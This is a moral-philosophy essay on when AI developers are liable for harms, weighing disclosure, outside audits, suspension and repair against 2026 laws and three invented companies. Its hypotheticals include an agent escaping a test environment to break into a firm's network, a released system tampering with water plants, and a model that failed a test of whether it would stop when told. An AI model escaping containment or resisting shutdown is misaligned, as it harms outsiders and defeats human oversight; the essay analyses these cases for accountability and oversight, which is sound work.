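The responsibility account does not justify violence against people who work at AI companies, because nobody is liable to a harm that would not avert any danger. A company divides its work among many people, so if one of them were injured, her colleagues would carry on with the same models and the danger would remain.

Violence is also unnecessary. The pedestrian has only a few seconds to act and nobody to call, but people who fear an AI model can go to regulators, courts, legislators and journalists. A government can order a company to stop without hurting anyone. McMahan makes necessity part of liability, so these alternatives rule out force even against someone the company could not easily replace.

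Even if governments act too slowly, that does not make violence effective, and an attacker would only be guessing that a particular employee's work will cause a disaster.

An attacker also could not defend the violence as a way to frighten others into stopping. Harming someone for that purpose may require the kind of culpability McMahan (2012) describes in *Individual Liability in War*, where a man has tampered with your brakes in the hope of killing you, and you can avoid going over a cliff only by steering into him. A researcher who does her job carefully has done nothing like that. Even a reckless researcher would not be liable to violence, because attacking her would still be neither necessary nor effective. Anyone who attacked her would himself pose an unjust threat, with far less excuse than the driver.

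Employees more plausibly have a duty to speak up about dangers they discover. McMahan says something similar about civilians whose country is fighting an unjust war. If their connection to the war gives them any duty, it is to oppose the war, and those who take reasonable steps to do so have fulfilled it.

### Duties to help without responsibility

Tadros has a different explanation of why people may have to bear burdens. A child is drowning in a pond, and only you can save her. Suppose you must save her if you would lose a finger, but not if you would lose a foot. Tadros thinks that if you refuse, someone else may throw you in so that the child can climb to safety, even though you will lose the finger. Others may enforce your duty to rescue her although you did not put her in danger.

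A government could make an AI developer help for the same reason. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a water company's network, and only the developer's records show which systems the agent altered. The developer should hand over those records quickly, even if nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

Tadros thinks people have stronger duties if they contributed to a danger, even innocently. For example, someone might give money to a charity for twenty years and then learn that it is a front for criminals planning a murder. Tadros thinks this donor has a stronger duty to prevent the murder than a stranger has, and perhaps a stronger one still if the charity was paying them a salary. He compares this case to that of countries that grew rich by contributing to global warming before anyone knew it was dangerous.

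McMahan accepts that an enforceable duty can justify imposing a harm, but he doesn't call this liability, because the person need not have lost any right through her own conduct. He thinks this disagreement is mostly about a word. He adds, however, that people should normally have the chance to do their duty before anyone forces them to. Someone who refuses can become liable to more than the duty originally required, if that is necessary to make her comply.

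McMahan also thinks Tadros asks too much of people who merely contribute or benefit, and repeats his objection that Tadros's view would burden a warring state's foreign trading partners too. He accepts only that people who gained from the wrong itself should give up that gain, but no more, if this would help the victims. On this basis, an investor who made $2 million from a model that did $50 million of damage would owe at most $2 million.

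A careful developer's profits are not obviously wrongful gains. The clearest example of a wrongful gain would be money a company saved by leaving out a safeguard it should have installed.

The two philosophers also disagree about an engineer who builds a remote-controlled plane from a new material. For a reason no one could have discovered, the material interferes with the controls, and the plane heads towards a bystander. The bystander can save himself only by deflecting the plane into the engineer. Tadros thinks the bystander may do so, because the engineer has contributed to the danger and benefited from the project. McMahan considers the benefit irrelevant. In his view, the engineer is liable because he sent a large object, built with untested technology, over people's heads, and he would be liable even if he had lost money on the project.

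McMahan's example of the engineer is the closest he comes to the situation of a frontier developer. His verdict is plausible only if the engineer, like the careful driver, could foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing its cause. If so, a developer cannot use its model's novelty as an excuse, because the novelty was a reason to expect trouble.

In *Liability and Culpability*, Oliver (2018) doubts that duties explain liabilities. He imagines royal guards who promise to sacrifice themselves for their king but refuse to let anyone else sacrifice them. If a boulder is rolling towards the king, the guards may have an enforceable duty to divert it into their own guardroom. But if they cannot reach it, Oliver thinks nobody else may divert it into the guardroom. In the pond case, he thinks your duty to save the child and other people's permission to throw you in both exist because a death is much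 worse than a lost finger.

If Oliver is right, the danger posed by a company's models can justify a government inspection even if the company never promised to allow one. A promise gives the company an additional reason to cooperate.

### From disclosure to repair

Heavier burdens generally require more responsibility. The table ranks them from least to most, alongside the closest law or commitment as of December 2026.

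| Burden | What justifies it | Closest law or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Help in an emergency, at modest cost | Being able to help | Corrective measures under the EU's code of practice |
| Surrender of gains | Having gained from a wrong; no more than the gain | No direct match |
| Disclosure | Running an activity that may endanger others | New York's incident reports; EU requests for information |
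| Outside evaluation | A plausible danger that outsiders cannot otherwise check | Illinois audits; White House accord; embedded evaluators |
| Cost of precautions | A foreseeable risk of serious harm | New York's safety frameworks; EU duties to reduce risk |
| Suspension at the company's own expense | A significant probability of serious harm | EU power to restrict access to a model |
| Repair of the damage | Responsibility for an actual threat | Ordinary law of damages |

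Disclosure is usually a light burden, and people cannot protect themselves from a danger they have not heard about. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, they must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. California allows 15 days for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked additional questions about models that pose systemic risks. It has also launched a whistleblower tool that employees can use to report concerns.

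Disclosure can do harm if the information is sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors, and some is commercially valuable. This is a good reason to let a few outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, rather than to publish everything.

Such evaluation is more intrusive, so no one should insist on it unless the company's activity is plausibly dangerous. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. Under the White House accord, the main American developers have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* warns that this commitment is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders see.

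So far, the companies have kept their promises unevenly. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments of the risks. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide reports that the two already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should have significant commercial dealings with a company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

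On McMahan's view, others have little reason to compel a company that voluntarily gives evaluators proper access. The case for compulsion becomes stronger if the company offers less access than the danger requires. Illinois's audits are useful because they don't depend on a company's goodwill.

Evaluation must also do some good, since nobody is liable to bear a useless burden. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A company that ignored its evaluators could not fairly cite this as a reason to refuse them, because the company itself would have made the evaluation useless. A better response than excusing the company would be to make the release of a model depend on what the evaluators find.

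If a company's activity carries a foreseeable risk of serious harm, the company can be made to pay for precautions, just as the farmer can be made to drain his reservoir. In New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, currently every quarter.

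McMahan's account does not easily explain the revenue threshold, since a smaller company with an equally dangerous model is just as responsible for the danger. Tadros's pond example suggests a better explanation. What you must do for the child depends on how much you would have to sacrifice, and the same paperwork is a greater sacrifice for a small company. This is a reason to simplify the paperwork, but not to let a small company skip a precaution that would prevent a disaster.

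New York's attention to internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents, but by October it had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree. Whatever the law turns out to be, the moral case for precautions depends on the risk to outsiders, and selling the model does not create that risk.

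Suspending a model is a heavier burden, because the company loses income and its customers lose a service. A government may sometimes impose such a burden on people who bear no responsibility, for instance by making a traveller isolate after a stranger on a plane has exposed her to a dangerous infection. But she has a good claim to compensation for her lost wages, whereas a company that knowingly took a significant risk for its own purposes has a much weaker claim to compensation for its lost profits. Responsibility therefore matters more in deciding who should pay for a suspension than in deciding whether to impose one.

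*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had the power to restrict access to models since 2 August. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, were voluntary, and it could end them when it chose.

The benefit of a suspension depends partly on what other companies do. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, suspending one of them almost halves the risk. But if the second company would sell an equally dangerous model to the same customers a week later, suspending only the first company's model would achieve little. Since burdens need to be effective, this favours rules that cover every developer.

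A suspension can also do more harm than good. McMahan accepts that consequences may override a person's liability. If the careful driver is twenty years old and the pedestrian is ninety-five with less than a month to live, it may be wrong for the pedestrian to kill the driver in self-defense. Similarly, it could be wrong to prevent a few minor frauds by switching off a model that hospitals depend on, even if the developer is responsible for the frauds.

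Fines fit McMahan's claim that people who refuse to do their duty can become liable to more than the duty itself. But a fine has to be large enough to change what a company does. New York's penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, or $600 million for the same company, which is eleven days' revenue. Neither penalty counts as surrendering gains, because its size does not depend on how much the company gained and the money does not go to the victims.

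Of the burdens short of force, full repair requires the most responsibility. A bystander may have to give modest help, but it would be unfair to make him rebuild a stranger's hospital. A developer whose model wrecked the hospital can owe far more, and if it was reckless, it should pay for all the damage it can afford to. On the responsibility account, a developer that disclosed what it knew, paid for sensible precautions and stopped when the danger became clear would still owe a large share. But it could reasonably ask the people who benefited from its model to contribute the rest.

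## Three invented developers judged by the test

The three frontier developers here are invented. Company A follows the best known practice, but one of its agents leaves a test environment and costs an uninvolved firm $20 million. Company B is just as careful, but a system it has released is endangering many people. Company C releases a model after overriding its own failed safety test, and no harm follows. On McMahan's account, A owes millions and C may owe nothing, although most people would be hardest on C.

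We can judge any developer by asking the same questions in the same order:

1. Could it foresee a risk of this kind?
2. Did the facts justify what it did?
3. Did an actual threat arise?
4. Does the threat trace back to the developer, whatever the system itself chose?
5. How responsible is the developer?
6. What burden fits?

A developer is not liable if it could not have foreseen the risk, if the facts justified its act, if no threat arose, or if the threat does not trace back to the developer. Otherwise, its degree of responsibility helps determine what it must bear.

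### Company A and the escaped agent

Suppose developer A tested whether its agent could find security flaws. It isolated the agent, monitored it and stopped the test within minutes of the first alert. By then the agent had used a fault that nobody knew about to enter a logistics firm's network, and repairs and missed deliveries cost the firm $20 million.

A could not have predicted the fault, but it isolated the agent because it knew that agents sometimes break out. The risk was therefore foreseeable. The test had a good purpose, but the facts justify it only if someone who knew exactly what the agent would do would have been right to go ahead. Anyone who knew that would have fixed the fault and run the test a day later. The test might have been justified if it had revealed a flaw that criminals were about to use against hospitals and there had been no time for a delay.

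The threat was real, since it ended in damage. It traces back to A, which trained the agent, gave it the task and ran it. A did nothing wrong, so its responsibility is minimal.

The appropriate burden for A is repair. If only A and the logistics firm can bear the loss, A should pay all $20 million, because the firm did nothing to bring it about. But money is easy to share, and A can ask why nobody else should contribute. According to Bazargan, McMahan's supporters reason that a minimally responsible person should ideally bear a small part of the harm and everyone else in the world should share the rest. If A's part were 5%, it would pay $1 million, and the remaining $19 million would come to about a quarter of a cent per person. Nobody could collect that, but a compensation fund that all frontier developers paid into would come closer to it than charging A alone. Until such a fund exists,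 A should pay the firm.

A's directors might agree that A ought to pay but deny that anyone may force it to. *Defensive and Remedial Liability* separates the question of whether someone has a duty to compensate from the question of whether others may impose the cost on them. On Tadros's view, an enforceable duty to compensate makes it permissible to impose the cost, so a court official who makes A compensate the firm does not wrong A.

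### Company B and the two shutdowns

B's system runs on a cloud service that many other businesses use. Soon after release, it starts interfering with the controls of water plants. Nobody has fallen ill yet. Withdrawing the system for good would remove the danger and cost B $5 billion. Shutting down the cloud service for two days would also remove the danger, because engineers would have time to repair the system, but it would cost the service's other customers $1 billion. These customers have never used B's system.

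The risk was foreseeable, because B knew that its system could operate other computers and had taken precautions against this kind of interference. The system may do a great deal of good, but B could have repaired the flaw before release and still achieved nearly all of that good, so the facts did not justify releasing it when B did. The threat is real, though it has not yet harmed anyone, and it traces back to B, which trained and released the system. B's responsibility is minimal so far. If B learned of the danger on Monday and kept the system running until Thursday to protect its revenue, it would be at fault.

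B should bear the cost of removing the danger, but a regulator need not order the shutdown that costs B $5 billion. It could order the cheaper shutdown and make B reimburse the customers. B would then lose $1 billion, and the customers would lose nothing. The larger loss is therefore unnecessary, and on McMahan's view nobody is liable to an unnecessary harm.

The difference between B's loss and the customers' loss matters only if B cannot reimburse them, perhaps because they are spread over a hundred countries and cannot prove what they lost. If the losses were equal, B's slight responsibility would make it liable, as it does the careful driver. McMahan does not say how much greater B's loss could be, but his paralysis case implies a limit, since an innocent person must give up a finger to save a minimally responsible person's arms.

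Suppose the brakes fail on a careful driver's van, and it rolls towards a playground. A passer-by can stop it by steering it into a wall, which will wreck the $30,000 van, or by pushing a stranger's property into its path. Nobody will be able to pay the stranger back. If the property is a $25,000 car, the passer-by should wreck the van. If it is a $30 bicycle, he should sacrifice the bicycle, even though its owner had nothing to do with the danger. The driver's responsibility stops being decisive somewhere between these cases, but it is hard to say where.

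Bazargan's account lets us calculate a limit if we are willing to invent the inputs. Suppose B's system threatens $20 billion of harm and B is 5% responsible, so it is liable for $1 billion. Any loss beyond that counts at a discount, because B is more responsible than the customers. Both shutdowns impose a loss on somebody, so neither has the advantage of merely allowing harm. If the customers would lose *c*, and each extra dollar that B loses counts for only a fraction *w* of a dollar, B should bear the cost as long as it is no more than:

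$1 billion + *c*/*w*

The customers would lose $1 billion. If B's extra dollars count for 20 cents each, the discount that Bazargan's illustrative figures require to justify killing the careful driver, the limit is $6 billion, so B should bear the $5 billion shutdown. If they count for 50 cents, the limit is $3 billion, so the customers should bear their $1 billion loss. If the system threatened $100 billion of harm, B would be liable for the full $5 billion even without the discount.

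Counting a dollar as 20 cents is already severe for a company that took every care. A gap of five to one is therefore probably close to the most that minimal responsibility can settle, unless the threatened harm is so great that B is liable for the whole cost. The gap could be much wider if B had knowingly kept the system running. The number of customers also matters, because a loss of $1 billion is $500 each for two million customers but $100 million each for ten.

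Tadros might accept a wider gap even if B is blameless. He thinks the man whom a tornado has thrown down a well would have to lose a leg to save the person below, whereas a bystander might have to lose only a finger. If just being the source of a danger makes this much difference, B should have to bear even more because it chose to release the system. McMahan would reject the comparison, because he thinks the falling man is not liable at all.

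### Company C and the failed test

C's model failed a test of whether it would stop when told to. A senior manager overrode the result to meet a launch date. Two years later, C retired the model, which had harmed nobody.

C could foresee the danger because its own test had revealed it. The facts may have justified the release, since the model was useful and did no harm, but C's evidence at the time did not permit it. The reverse is true of A, whose evidence permitted its test although the facts did not justify it.

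No threat arose from C's model, so C has no damage to repair. In Bazargan's terms, C is fully responsible for a harm of zero. C was reckless, which makes it the most blameworthy of the three companies, but on the responsibility account, blame increases a developer's liability for a threat and does not create liability when there was no threat.

McMahan resists the view, which most readers will share, that the worst conduct carries the greatest liability. One of his reasons is that if people could be liable without posing a threat, it would be unclear which purposes could justify killing a man who tries to fire an empty gun at you. It might be permissible to kill him to save a stranger from somebody else, or to give his organs to patients who need transplants. Similarly, if recklessness alone made C liable, C might have to pay for the $20 million loss that A's agent caused the logistics firm,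 because C behaved much worse than A, even though C had nothing to do with that firm.

Tadros thinks that culpability can matter even without a threat. He adds an innocent bystander to his case of the two women who write to a hit man. If the victim can save himself only by forcing either the bystander or the woman whose letter got lost to protect him, he should choose the woman. This is convincing, but Tadros's explanation is that she, like the other woman, tried to have this man killed. C did not try to harm anyone, and its recklessness had no special connection to the logistics firm. At most, the argument might make C a better choice than a blameless developer if A were bankrupt and one of the other two had to pay.

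Lars Christie thinks a person can be liable without having caused a threat. He has in mind soldiers in an unjust war who are incompetent, have faulty equipment or go on futile missions. These soldiers at least try to contribute to the war. C made no comparable effort to harm people, so it might not be liable even if Christie is right.

C may still have to bear some costs. If the failed test revealed a significant risk, a regulator could have made C withdraw or repair the model at C's expense while people were using it, at least on the version of the account that McMahan gave in 2011. Suppose also that a hospital learned of the failed test and reasonably spent $300,000 disconnecting its systems from the model. C should pay the hospital. Tadros describes Ferzan as holding that people can be liable if they are to blame for making others believe in a threat, and McMahan's verdict on the practical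 joker supports the same conclusion.

### How the verdicts change

The table assumes that A and B are each 5% responsible and that B's system could cause $20 billion of harm. It omits the hospital's claim against C.

| Company | McMahan | Quong | Bazargan | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liable for the $20 million, but may ask others to contribute | Not liable to defensive harm; compensation is a separate question | Liable for $1 million; the other $19 million needs a further justification | Not liable |
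| B | Liable to reimburse the customers' $1 billion | Not liable unless it knowingly keeps the system running | Liable for $1 billion | Not liable unless it knowingly keeps the system running |
| C | Liable for precautions while there was a significant risk, but not for repair | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable, because its fault led to no threat |

Requiring fault protects A and B from liability but does not make C liable, because the usual version of this view requires culpability for an actual threat. A reader who wants C held responsible has to reject the threat requirement or look for a reason to punish C instead.

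Quong's verdict on A depends on whether compensation and defence have different moral grounds. Tadros finds it hard to believe that they do, because preventing a harm and compensating for it afterwards are so closely related. If the grounds are the same, anyone who accepts Quong's view of the careful driver should probably also conclude that A owes the logistics firm nothing. That seems a good reason either to hold that the grounds differ or to doubt Quong's view of the driver.

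On Quong's view, the people whom B's system endangers may defend themselves, but a regulator who is in no danger does not share their special permission. The regulator would have to justify a shutdown as the lesser evil, which favours the shutdown that costs $1 billion. If B knowingly kept the system running to protect its revenue, it would be treating people as if they had no right to be safe from it, and it would become liable. Quong also thinks the amount of harm to which someone is liable depends on how stringent a right she threatens to violate, and does not directly reflect her degree of responsibility. Few rights are more stringent than the right not to be killed, so a loss of $5 billion would probably be proportionate.

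Bazargan thinks we can measure responsibility only coarsely, perhaps in steps of five or ten percentage points, so the percentages in his column are approximate. Moving A up one five-point step, from 5% to 10%, would double its bill to $2 million.

### Common mistakes

People who apply the test to a fourth company are likely to make some of the following mistakes:

- They take "permissible" to mean justified by the facts. A's directors can truthfully say that their decision was reasonable, but that describes only the evidence they had. C's directors would make the reverse mistake if they said that the release must have been permissible because nobody got hurt.
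- They treat liability as desert. A has to pay $20 million that it does not deserve to lose, while C may deserve a penalty although it has no damage to repair.
- They infer permission from liability. A would not be wronged by losing $20 million, but Tadros points out that harming a liable person can wrong somebody else. If the logistics firm collected its money by seizing A's servers, and a town's flood warnings depended on them, it could wrong the people who lived there.
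- They infer liability from permission. A regulator may be permitted to impose a $1 billion loss on the cloud service's customers to save lives, but the customers are not liable to that loss. Anyone who overlooked this might conclude that they had no claim to get their money back.
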